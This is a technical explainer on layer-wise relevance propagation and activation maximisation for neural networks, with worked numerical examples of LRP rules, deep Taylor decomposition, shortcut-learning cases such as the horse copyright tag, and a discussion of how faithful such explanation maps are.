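# Layer-wise relevance propagation and activation maximisation: how they work and how faithful they are

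## What the two methods are asked to show

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and activation maximisation are two techniques for finding out what a trained neural network responds to. LRP starts from a single input, such as a photograph, and passes the network's output back through its layers to give every pixel a relevance score. Activation maximisation searches for an input, usually a synthetic image, that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. Engineers use both to check whether an accurate network is accurate for good reasons, and climate scientists and others also use them to look for patterns in their data. Both methods produce pictures, and people readily accept a picture that looks right, but it is harder to check whether it also matches what the network computes.

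### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reports a successful diagnosis involving photographs of horses. It compares two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One is a deep neural network. The other is a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that turns small patches of an image into statistics and passes these to a linear model. The network was clearly better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.12% against 59.99%. This measure rewards a classifier for ranking pictures that contain the object above pictures that don't. On horses, the two were almost equal, with 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. Judging by test scores alone, a reader would have assumed that both had learned what a horse looks like.

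The LRP map for the network placed relevance on the horse itself, while the map for the Fisher vector classifier placed almost all of it in the bottom-left corner of the photograph, where the researchers found a copyright tag on close inspection. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, later reported similar tags on about a fifth of the benchmark's horse images, which came from the same horse-themed online repository. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organisers and competitors had overlooked the tags for many years.

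Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this suspicion by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner also vanished, while the rest of the map stayed the same. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output. They also pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier had correctly found no horse in the original picture, but it found one after the tag was added.

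Deep networks can also learn such shortcuts. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a deep model trained to treat the same benchmark's horses as anomalies, and its heatmaps also highlighted the watermark. The network in the horse comparison had a different shortcut, for aeroplanes. It accepted only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs by copying their border pixels outwards, which for a plane in flight gives smooth strips of blue. The network had learned to treat those strips as partial evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers again tested this by changing the images. Filling the strips with random noise cut the aeroplane score most, and filling them with plain sky blue cut it least. Adding blue strips to pictures without an aeroplane raised their aeroplane score. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through the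 LRP maps for all 20 classes by eye, and noticed it only after a clustering program had sorted the maps into groups.

These cases support LRP because the effect of the edits on the classifier does not depend on LRP, so they would also have exposed a wrong map. But the evidence is limited, because LRP is a family of rules. The version that found the tag was used on a classifier that was not a neural network, and it may not behave like the version someone else chooses for a deep network. The cases are also somewhat selected, since a map that highlighted nothing in particular would probably not have led to a paper.

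### Layers, scores and gradients

A neural network consists of simple computing units, called neurons, arranged in a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and applies a simple function to the sum. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. LRP and activation maximisation are applied after training and do not change them.

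The most common such function is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For a neuron with weights 3 and -1 and no bias, inputs of 2 and 1 give 6 - 1 = 5, so the activation is 5. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 3 - 4 = -1, so the activation is 0.

A classifier computes one output score for each class, and a softmax usually converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. As a result, the probability of "horse" can rise merely because the score for "cow" has dropped. LRP therefore normally starts from the score before the softmax, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes.

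The gradient gives, for each input value, the rate at which the output changes when that value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training needs gradients too, so any standard neural network software can compute them in one backward pass.

### One input, or the whole concept

LRP is used to identify what in a particular input produced the output, while activation maximisation is used to find what a unit responds to most, without reference to any particular input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) makes much the same distinction between explaining a decision about one example and finding a prototype of a class.

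For the horse classifier, an LRP map can show that the decision on one photograph depended mainly on the tag, while the decision on another photograph, without a tag, depended on something else, often the wooden hurdles of a showjumping course. If a network relied on the tag in the same way, activation maximisation on its "horse" output might produce an image containing a smudge of lettering. That would hint that lettering matters for the class as a whole, but it wouldn't identify which photographs the network had classified because of it.

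To learn about a particular photograph, one has to ask which of its features mattered. Activation maximisation's search can be made to stay close to the photograph, but Montavon and colleagues point out that the stronger this constraint is, the more the result resembles the photograph, until the method simply returns the original and shows nothing new about it.

Activation maximisation is the older method. Erhan and colleagues described it in 2009. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the class scores of large image classifiers, in a paper that also used gradients to map the important pixels of a single image. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in July 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, although Landecker and colleagues had already propagated scores backwards through a different kind of layered model.

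### Sensitivity and attribution

A map of important pixels can mean two different things, and a function with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Let f = 3a - b, with a = 2 and b = 1, so f = 5.

Sensitivity measures how much f changes when an input changes slightly. If a rises by a small amount, f rises by three times as much, and if b rises, f falls by as much as b rose. The sensitivities to a and b are therefore 3 and -1, which together form the gradient. They would still be 3 and -1 at a = 200.

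Attribution measures how much of the output, 5, each input accounts for relative to a reference input, called the baseline. With a baseline of a = 0 and b = 0, a contributes 3 × 2 = 6 and b contributes -1 × 1 = -1, which add up to 5. Here attribution gives the same result as gradient times input, which multiplies each input's value by the slope for that input.

The baseline matters more than one might expect. Bach and colleagues, in introducing LRP, proposed to measure contributions from a point where the classifier's output is zero, the point at which it is most uncertain. But many points satisfy that. The pair a = 1, b = 3 also gives f = 0, and from there the attributions look different:

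| Input | Value | Sensitivity | Attribution from (0, 0) | Attribution from (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| b | 1 | -1 | -1 | 2 |
| Sum | | | 5 | 5 |

The sign of b's contribution has flipped. The value of b lowers the output compared with a baseline of zero, but raises it compared with a baseline of 3, because b is below 3. Both columns are correct, but they measure contributions from different baselines. In a climate model, the baseline may be zero or the average state of the ocean, and the choice can determine whether a region appears to favour a forecast or count against it.

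A correct total also doesn't guarantee a sensible division. Bach and colleagues give a deliberately poor rule that divides the output in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring its sign. For f = 3a - b, the rule assigns about 4.29 to a and about 0.71 to b. These add up to the output, 5, but b gets a positive score even though it lowered the output.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and attribution with a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map would mark the flowers, because changing those pixels could uncover more of the bird and raise the "rooster" score. An attribution map should mark the pixels that led the network to classify the image as a rooster, and the LRP map in this example marks the red comb and wattle.

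Lapuschkin and colleagues got a similar result with a network they trained to play the video game Breakout. LRP relevance lay on the ball, while the gradient was strongest in the area around it, where a ball would have changed the predicted score most. They counted this in LRP's favour and found its maps clearer. But clarity is a judgement about how a map looks to a person, and the gradient map was a reasonable picture of what gradients measure, which is how sensitive the score is to changes in the input.

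### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. These are the usual names for the two standards.

Suppose we have two maps for the Fisher vector classifier and a tagged horse photograph. One highlights the tag in the corner, and the other highlights the horse's head and legs. The edited pictures showed that the first map is faithful, but it would seem broken to anyone who expects a horse detector to rely on the horse. The second map is false, yet a researcher who ranked explanation methods by how sensible their maps look would keep it and reject the first, which revealed the classifier's fault.

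The harm from that mistake depends on who is relying on the map. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge will act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it is wrong. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input. This standard is sensible for LRP and activation maximisation too, though it makes the evidence harder to combine, since a good result on photographs may be weak evidence for rainfall data.

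### What each kind of evidence can test

There is no record of a network's reasons to compare a map with, so every test of faithfulness uses an indirect measure. These measures rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validation an open problem.

Randomisation tests replace the trained weights with random ones and compare the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. A change is only weak evidence that the map is faithful, because a map could depend on the weights and still misrepresent them. Mathematical analysis can go further and prove that a propagation rule discards certain information for a whole class of networks. How much the proof matters in practice depends on how closely real networks meet its conditions.

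Perturbation experiments are a large-scale version of removing the copyright tag from one picture. The experimenter alters the parts of the input that a map ranks highest and records how far the output falls. The great strength of these experiments is that they test the map against the network's actual behaviour. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that they assume each part of an input contributes independently of the others. An image with parts removed may also be unlike anything in the network's training data.

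Researchers can make a more direct comparison by building a problem whose answer they already know, such as a formula with a known contribution from each input. They then have to make sure that the network learned the formula. Otherwise they could mark a map wrong for faithfully showing the network's mistake.

Tests with people are the easiest to misinterpret. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that highlight meaningful words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model produced its output. Asking people to predict the model's output from the explanation comes closer to a test of faithfulness, because their predictions are compared with what the model actually did.

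## How layer-wise relevance propagation works

LRP divides a network's output score among its inputs. It first assigns the whole score to the output neuron as its relevance. It then splits that relevance among the neurons that feed the output neuron, splits each of their shares among the neurons in the layer below, and continues down to the pixels or other input values.

Bach and colleagues defined the method through two requirements, which do not specify exactly how a neuron's relevance is divided. The shares a neuron passes to the layer below must add up to its relevance, and its relevance must equal the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above. If both requirements hold everywhere, the relevance in every layer sums to the output, a property called conservation.

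A split can have the correct total without being sensible, as with the deliberately poor rule for 3a - b. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) note in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that even a map with the whole score on the first pixel would satisfy conservation.

### The basic rule on a small network

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is enough to compare the rules:

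- h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- output = 2·h1 + h2

With x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, h1 is 1, h2 is 3 and the output is 5. As long as both hidden neurons are active, the output simplifies to 3·x1 - x2, the function we used earlier to illustrate sensitivity and attribution.

The basic rule, LRP-0, splits relevance in proportion to each neuron's contribution, which is its activation multiplied by the weight of its connection. At the output, h1 contributes 2 × 1 = 2 and h2 contributes 3, so their relevances are 2 and 3.

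Next, LRP splits the relevance of h1, which is 2. The contributions to h1 are 2 from x1 and -1 from x2, which sum to 1. x1 therefore gets 2/1 of the relevance, or 4, and x2 gets -1/1 of it, or -2. The relevance of h2 is 3, and its contributions are 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, which sum to 3, so x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 1. In total, x1 has a relevance of 6 and x2 has a relevance of -1. These sum to 5, as conservation requires.

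Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give a general formula that covers this rule and several others:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ·ρ(wⱼₖ) / (ε + Σᵢ aᵢ·ρ(wᵢₖ)) ] · Rₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k in the upper layer, aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the lower layer, and wⱼₖ is the weight between them. The inner sum runs over all the neurons that feed k. The function ρ can change the weights before the split, and ε is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. The basic rule sets ρ(w) = w and ε = 0.

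The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues breaks the calculation for one layer into four steps. For the step from the hidden neurons to the inputs, the basic rule gives:

1. Add up the contributions to each hidden neuron: 1 for h1 and 3 for h2.
2. Divide each hidden neuron's relevance by its sum: 2/1 = 2 and 3/3 = 1.
3. For each input, multiply these ratios by the connecting weights and add the products: 1×2 + 1×1 = 3 for x1, and -1×2 + 1×1 = -1 for x2.
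4. Multiply each result by the input's value: 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × (-1) = -1.

Neural network libraries already contain fast code for the first and third steps, so computing an LRP map takes about as long as one forward and one backward pass.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

The numbers 3 and -1 in step 3 are the gradient of the output. The four steps show why the basic rule gives gradient times input in any ReLU network without biases.

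In a ReLU network, these steps give each neuron a relevance equal to its activation times the output's gradient with respect to that activation. This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is the score itself and whose gradient is 1. If it is true of one layer, it is also true of the layer below. An active ReLU neuron's activation equals the sum of its contributions, so the division in step 2 cancels the activation and leaves only the gradient. Step 3 multiplies these gradients by the weights and adds them up, which is how the chain rule computes the gradient one layer down. Step 4 multiplies the result by the lower neuron's activation, which again gives activation times gradient. The same argument applies to each layer down to the inputs. An inactive neuron passes down neither relevance nor gradient, so it adds nothing to either calculation.

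Applying the basic rule throughout a ReLU network therefore gives the same result as gradient times input. The resulting map also has that method's baseline of zero. Koenen and Wright (2023) warn in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that an all-zero input may not be neutral for the prediction and can lie outside the data.

### What biases do to the total

Most trained networks have biases, which break conservation by absorbing some of the relevance. Suppose h2 has a bias of 1, so that h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) = 4 and the output is 6. The relevance of h2 is now 4, of which 2 goes to x1, 1 to x2 and 1 to the bias. The inputs still end up with 6 and -1, which sum to 5, and the bias receives the remaining 1. Arras and colleagues describe a bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. It receives relevance like any other neuron but has no connections below it,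 so the relevance stays there.

A negative bias has the opposite effect. With a bias of -1 on h2, the output is 4 and the inputs still receive 5 in total. As long as the bias stays in the denominator, the map in both cases still equals gradient times input but no longer adds up to the score.

Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be redistributed over the inputs. In the example with a bias of 1, dividing it equally would give 6.5 and -0.5, which restores the total of 6. But the inputs then get credit for an amount the network adds regardless of their values. It seems more honest to leave the gap in the total and report its size.

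### The ε, αβ and γ rules

The basic rule can produce very large relevance values when large contributions nearly cancel. If x1 were 100 and x2 were 99, h1 would still be 1 and its relevance would still be 2, but the rule would split that 2 into 200 and -198. Koenen and Wright explain that these magnified values can accumulate over many layers and cause problems with the computer's numerical precision. The division also fails when the contributions sum to exactly zero.

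Bach and colleagues introduced the ε rule to keep the shares within bounds. It adds ε to a positive denominator and subtracts it from a negative one, which makes every share smaller. With ε = 1, the relevances of h1 and h2 become 2/6 × 5 = 1.67 and 3/6 × 5 = 2.5. One layer down, the inputs receive about 2.92 and -0.21. These sum to 2.71, so the rule has absorbed almost half of the output.

The loss is uneven. In the lower layer, h1 loses half of its relevance because its contributions of 2 and -1 partly cancel, leaving a sum of only 1. The contributions to h2 have the same sign, so it loses only a quarter. A larger ε therefore suppresses weak or contradictory evidence, which makes the map sparser and less noisy. That can help a reader, but it also means a map may be clean simply because ε was set high. If ε is very large, almost all the relevance disappears.

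The αβ rule, also from the original LRP paper, avoids the cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ α·(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ - β·(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σᵢ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻ ] · Rₖ, with α - β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts of each contribution. The first fraction distributes α times the relevance among the inputs that excite the neuron, and the second distributes β times the relevance, with its sign reversed, among the inputs that inhibit it. Neither denominator can shrink through cancellation, because each sums terms of only one sign. Users need to check which notation their software uses, since Bach and colleagues, followed by Koenen and Wright, put a plus sign between the two fractions and require α + β = 1. In their notation, the setting α = 2 and β = 1 from the formula above becomes α = 2 and β = -1.

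That setting, called α2β1, was an early favourite. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) recommends it for its sharp, "nice-looking" heatmaps and because it can show evidence against a class. But nothing inhibits h2 in the example, so the second fraction is zero divided by zero. If a program adds a tiny stabilising number to avoid the error, that fraction becomes zero, and h2 passes down 6 units of relevance although it had only 3. Conservation then fails in the same way at every neuron that has no inhibiting inputs.

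Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the α1β0 rule, which drops the negative contributions. In the general formula, this means ρ(w) = w⁺, the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. All 2 units of relevance from h1 now go to x1, because the weight from x2 to h1 is negative. The relevance of h2 still splits into 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, so the totals are 4 for x1 and 1 for x2.

The γ rule came later and lies between the basic rule and α1β0. It replaces each weight w with ρ(w) = w + γ·w⁺, which strengthens positive weights and leaves negative ones unchanged. With γ = 1, positive weights double, so the contributions to h1 are 4 and -1. x1 then gets 4/3 of h1's relevance of 2, about 2.67, and x2 gets about -0.67. Adding the 2 and 1 from h2 gives the inputs totals of about 4.67 and 0.33. A γ of zero gives the basic rule, and as γ grows the result approaches that of α1β0.

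| Rule | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, or gradient times input | 6 | -1 | 5 |
| ε = 1 | 2.92 | -0.21 | 2.71 |
| γ = 1 | 4.67 | 0.33 | 5 |
| α1β0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

### Positive relevance for an input that lowers the output

Raising x2 in this network lowers the output, from 6 at x2 = 0 to 4.9 at x2 = 1.1. Yet the α1β0 rule gives x2 a relevance of 1, which marks it as evidence for the output. The γ rule with γ = 1 also gives x2 a positive relevance, but a smaller one.

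x2 excites h2 and inhibits h1, and the inhibition matters more because h1 counts double in the output. The α1β0 rule records only the excitation. A positive score under this rule means that the input feeds something that supported the output through positive weights, but the output would not necessarily have been lower without that input. A red patch on an α1β0 map may therefore mark an input that lowered the forecast.

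When the output is positive, α1β0 cannot produce a negative score, so the absence of negative scores on such a map is also not evidence about the data. Positivity was one of the properties Montavon, Bach and colleagues wanted from a map, and they acknowledged that it assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. That assumption may be tolerable for a network that detects whether an object is present, but it is much stronger for one that weighs a warm patch of ocean against a cold one.

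In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues illustrate an argument for the α1β0 rule with a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. For inputs of 2 and 1.99, gradient times input assigns the whole output to the first input. If the values are swapped, it assigns everything to the second, although the output has not changed. The α1β0 rule gives about 1.005 and 0.995 in the first case and the reverse in the second, so a tiny change in the data makes only a tiny change to the map. Montavon and colleagues treat this continuity as a mark of a good explanation. However, removing the second input in the first case would leave the output at exactly 2, and α1β0 still gives that input almost half the credit. Whether that is a fault depends on whether an explanation should credit an input that would have determined the output if the other had been missing.

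### Deep Taylor decomposition and the hidden baselines

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by judgement. In their 2015 paper on deep Taylor decomposition, Montavon and colleagues tried to derive such rules from a principle.

The principle is the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a chosen reference point plus its slope there times the distance from that point. If the reference point is a root point, where the function is zero, only the slope terms remain. Each input's share of the output is the function's slope with respect to that input, times the difference between the input's value and its value at the root point. The root point is therefore a baseline in the sense used earlier.

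For a whole deep network, searching for a root point (a nearby image with a score of zero) is slow and may fail. Bach and colleagues warned that the search may also find an image that looks identical to the original, so the differences would explain nothing to a person. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by treating one neuron at a time and using a formula to calculate each neuron's root point.

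The relevance of h1 in the example is 2·ReLU(x1 - x2). This falls to zero wherever x1 and x2 are equal, so any point of the form (r, r) can serve as its root point. The slopes are 2 for x1 and -2 for x2, which makes the shares 2 × (2 - r) and -2 × (1 - r). They add up to 2 whatever r is. Each rule corresponds to a different choice:

| Baseline for h1 | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
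| (0, 0) | 4 | -2 | Basic |
| (0.67, 0.67) | 2.67 | -0.67 | γ = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | α1β0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 1 | w² |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | None of these |

The α1β0 rule reaches its baseline by lowering only the inputs that excite the neuron, until the neuron is about to switch off. For h1, it lowers x1 from 2 to 1 and leaves x2 unchanged, so x2 gets no share of h1's relevance. For h2, both inputs are excitatory, so the rule lowers both to zero. The final map of 4 and 1 therefore mixes two baselines, one with x2 at its actual value and one with x2 at zero. x2 ends up with a positive score because this mix leaves out its inhibition of h1 but counts its excitation of h2.

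This derivation also explains why the input layer needs a rule of its own. The α1β0 search assumes that activations can't be negative. That is true after a ReLU but often false for the data. For inputs that can take any real value, the nearest root point leads to the w² rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ wᵢⱼ² / Σₘ wₘⱼ² ] · Rⱼ

The w²-rule splits relevance according to the squared weights and ignores the input values. In the example, every weight into the hidden layer is 1 or -1, so x1 and x2 each get 2.5, although x1 is twice as large as x2.

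Pixels have a fixed range, from a lowest value l to a highest value h, and for these the paper derives the zᴮ rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (xᵢwᵢⱼ - lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ - hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₘ (xₘwₘⱼ - lₘwₘⱼ⁺ - hₘwₘⱼ⁻) ] · Rⱼ

Its search for a baseline moves each excitatory input towards the bottom of its range and each inhibitory input towards the top. If the example's inputs range from 0 to 3, the terms for h1 are 2 for x1 and -1 + 3 = 2 for x2. Each input therefore gets half of h1's relevance of 2, and adding the shares from h2 gives totals of 3 for x1 and 2 for x2. The score of x2 is positive partly because x2 is well below its maximum, and a higher value would have inhibited h1 more. Changing the stated maximum to 4 would change the totals to 2.8 and 2.2 without any change to the network or the data.

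Montavon, Bach and colleagues tested the derivation on a network that detects whether a pair of handwritten digits includes one from 0 to 3. With the w² and zᴮ rules, the relevance of the pixels added up to the output and was never negative, as the theory predicted. A Taylor expansion of the whole network around its nearest root did not account for a large part of the output. The test confirms that the rules conserve relevance, but it cannot confirm that they assign it to the right pixels, because a useless map that puts all the relevance on the first pixel would also add up to the output and never be negative.

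The derivation depends on conditions that real networks only partly meet. It requires biases to be zero or negative, because a positive bias can keep a neuron active even when all its inputs are zero. For large image networks that others had trained, the researchers treated positive biases as extra neurons that could receive a share of the relevance. The derivation also assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant. This is exactly true for h1, whose constant is its output weight of 2. In deeper layers the "constant" depends on the activations below, but the researchers argue that this dependence is too weak to matter.

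Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, criticize this foundation. They prove that the method reduces to a form of gradient times input if the root points do not move when a layer's input changes slightly. If the root points may depend on the input, the theory can justify any explanation. For example, the last row of the table of baselines for h1 gives x2 all the relevance of a neuron that x2 inhibits, yet the total is still correct. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, which divide credit among the members of a team and are the only method that satisfies a stated list of four conditions. Deep Taylor decomposition has no such list to determine which root points to use.

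Sixt and Landgraf also object to the expansion itself. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. The expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, and the usual way of computing deep Taylor relevance doesn't check this. In a small test network, they found a substantial number of inputs whose root points lay in a different region.

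Their critique weakens the claim that theory justifies the rules, though it doesn't make the rules useless. The derivation is still a good way to see what baseline a rule implies, but it gives little reason to prefer that baseline to another. A separate mathematical problem is that certain rules lose information from a network's later layers.

### Choosing what to explain

LRP starts from a single number, which in a classifier is the score of one class. This can be any class, not just the one with the highest score. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to text classifiers and computes relevance separately for each possible class, so one document can have a relevance map for every topic.

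A map for one class doesn't show what favoured that class over the others. If a patch of grass adds 2 to the scores for both "horse" and "cow", it can appear on both maps, even though it doesn't affect which class scores higher. To see what separated them, one can start the propagation from the difference between their scores.

A network that predicts a quantity rather than a class raises another difficulty, because the zero point of its output may be arbitrary. For example, the same temperature forecast is about 273 higher in kelvin than in degrees Celsius. If the final bias supplies this difference, a rule that includes biases will leave those 273 units in the bias. But if a program redistributes bias relevance over the inputs, the choice of unit will change the map.

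### Different rules at different depths

Many users combine several rules into a composite rule. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* examines networks that classify tissue images. It uses the ε rule with ε = 1 in the final fully connected layer, where every neuron connects to every neuron below, and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch. Montavon, Bach and colleagues used the zᴮ rule in the first layer and the α1β0 rule in all the layers above it.

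Combining rules makes sense because layers differ. For example, the inputs may be negative, while hidden activations can't be. Montavon and colleagues report in their tutorial that LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in fully connected layers, and a larger ε can make the relevance there sparser. But each rule has its own side effects. In the worked network, using ε = 1 at the output and α1β0 below gives relevances of 3.33 and 0.83, so the map loses part of the score and gives x2 the wrong sign.

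There is no agreed best combination of rules. Samek and colleagues concluded that no single rule works equally well for all models and data sets. For image networks, Montavon and colleagues recommend α1β0 in the hidden layers as a default, and α2β1 if the maps are too diffuse. However, they found α1β0 more stable on the deeper GoogleNet and α2β1 good on the shallower CaffeNet. For text networks, Arras and colleagues report that a small ε works well.

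If the defaults work poorly, the tutorial advises trying more rules and keeping the one that scores best on pixel-flipping, a perturbation experiment on single pixels or small patches. This is a reasonable way to choose a rule, but the winning rule's score is not independent evidence that the map is faithful unless the researcher measures it again on fresh data.

Anyone who reports an LRP result therefore has to say which rule they used in each layer, and the values of ε, γ, α and β, so that others can repeat the method.

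### Pooling, normalisation and gates

Some layers don't add up weighted inputs, so the general formula doesn't apply to them directly. Max-pooling, which is common in image networks, passes on only the largest of a group of activations. Bach and colleagues gave all the relevance to the largest activation, while Montavon, Bach and colleagues split it in proportion to the activations. If a pool contains 3, 2.9 and 0.1 and has a relevance of 6, the original approach gives 6, 0 and 0, and the proportional one gives 3, 2.9 and 0.1. The original approach matches what the layer computed on this input, but all the relevance jumps to the second neuron if its activation rises from 2.9 to just above 3. The proportional approach avoids this jump, but it credits neurons whose values the layer discarded.

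Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's sum, using an average and a spread from the training data. These numbers are fixed after training, so the layer only multiplies and adds, and a program can merge it into the weights and biases of the layer before. Suppose it subtracts 0.4 from the sum of h1 and divides by 0.2. The sum of 1 becomes 3, which is also what a neuron with weights of 5 and -5 and a bias of -2 would compute. Merging before applying LRP is safer, because the normalisation adds a bias that affects conservation. Its scale can also be negative, which reverses the sign of every weight. A program that skipped the layer and applied α1β0 to the original weights would then assign relevance to the inputs that lowered the neuron's normalised sum.

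Older image networks use local renormalisation, which divides a neuron's activation by a factor that grows with the activity of its neighbours. The factor changes with every image, so it can't be merged into the weights. The simplest treatment is to ignore the layer when propagating relevance backwards. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, instead used a Taylor expansion, which can give negative relevance to neighbours that suppressed the neuron. To test it, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with random colours and measured the area under the curve of the falling score, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the expansion lowered the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with ε = 0.01, and from 56.13 to 53.82 with α2β1. On two sets of larger photographs, it helped a lot with a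 small ε but made little difference with the αβ rules. In those tests, α1β0, the tutorial's later default, scored worst of the five settings tried.

Layers that multiply two signals need a separate rule. An LSTM, a network for sequences such as sentences or time series, multiplies a signal by a "gate" between 0 and 1 that controls how much of it gets through. Arras and colleagues give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Using the deep Taylor argument, they reason that the gate never reaches exactly zero, so the product is zero only where the signal is zero, and that the gate can have the same value at the baseline as in the data. An input that affects the output only by opening or closing gates therefore gets no relevance, however large its effect. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply signals and need their own rules.

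### Putting maps on a common scale

Raw relevance scores depend on the size of the output, so researchers usually rescale a map before displaying it. Bach and colleagues divided a map by its largest absolute value, which puts every score between -1 and 1. The basic rule's 6 and -1 become 1 and -0.17, and the α1β0 rule's 4 and 1 become 1 and 0.25.

Rescaling makes patterns easy to compare but removes information about their strength. Doubling both inputs of the example network to 4 and 2 doubles the output to 10 and the basic relevances to 12 and -2, but the rescaled map does not change. A weak prediction and a confident one can therefore produce equally vivid pictures. Rescaling also hides how much relevance ε or the biases absorbed, because the sum of the map is no longer related to the output.

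Scaling also affects the average of maps over many inputs. Rescaling each map first gives a day with a barely positive forecast as much weight as a day with an extreme one, while averaging the raw scores lets the strongest outputs dominate. Comparing strength across inputs requires one shared scale for all the maps. When comparing two rules on the same input, it is better to rescale each map separately and report the raw totals beside them.

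## How activation maximisation works

LRP takes an input as given, while activation maximisation has to find one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the problem as:

x* = the x that maximises a(x) - R(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation for the input x, and R(x) is a penalty on inputs the researcher wants to avoid, such as very large values or jagged images. The solution, x*, is the optimised input.

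Deep networks are too complicated to solve this directly, so programs use gradient ascent, which improves the input in many small steps. Training works in a similar way, but there the gradient changes the weights. The researcher has to choose:

1. A target, such as a hidden unit or the score for one class.
2. A starting input, usually random noise.
3. A step size. At each step, the program computes the gradient of a(x) - R(x) and adds a small multiple of it to the input.
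4. A penalty, and how heavily to weight it.
5. A stopping rule, such as a set level of activation or a fixed number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, always take 1,000.

### The search on a small network

The network from the LRP example computes f = 2·ReLU(x1 - x2) + ReLU(x1 + x2). Here f is the target, and the penalty is λ times the squared length of the input, λ(x1² + x2²). When both hidden neurons are active, f equals 3·x1 - x2, so its gradient is (3, -1). The gradient of the penalty is (2λ·x1, 2λ·x2). The search converges where the two gradients are equal, at x1 = 3/(2λ) and x2 = -1/(2λ).

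With λ = 0.5, this point is (3, -1). Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.5, each step covers half of the remaining distance:

| Step | x1 | x2 | f | f minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | -0.5 | 6.5 | 4.38 |
| 2 | 2.5 | -0.75 | 8.25 | 4.84 |
| 3 | 2.75 | -0.875 | 9.13 | 4.96 |
| Limit | 3 | -1 | 10 | 5 |

With λ = 0.05, the optimum is (30, -10) and f reaches 100. The ratio of the two inputs is still 3 to -1 because it comes from the network, and the penalty only sets their size. A stronger response therefore doesn't mean the search found a better pattern. (In a network with biases, λ can also change the pattern.) Without a penalty, f has no maximum, since doubling the input always doubles the output.

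Limits on the input values can replace the penalty, but they also affect the result. If x1 and x2 must both lie between 0 and 3, the best input is (3, 0), which doesn't show that a negative x2 would have raised the output further.

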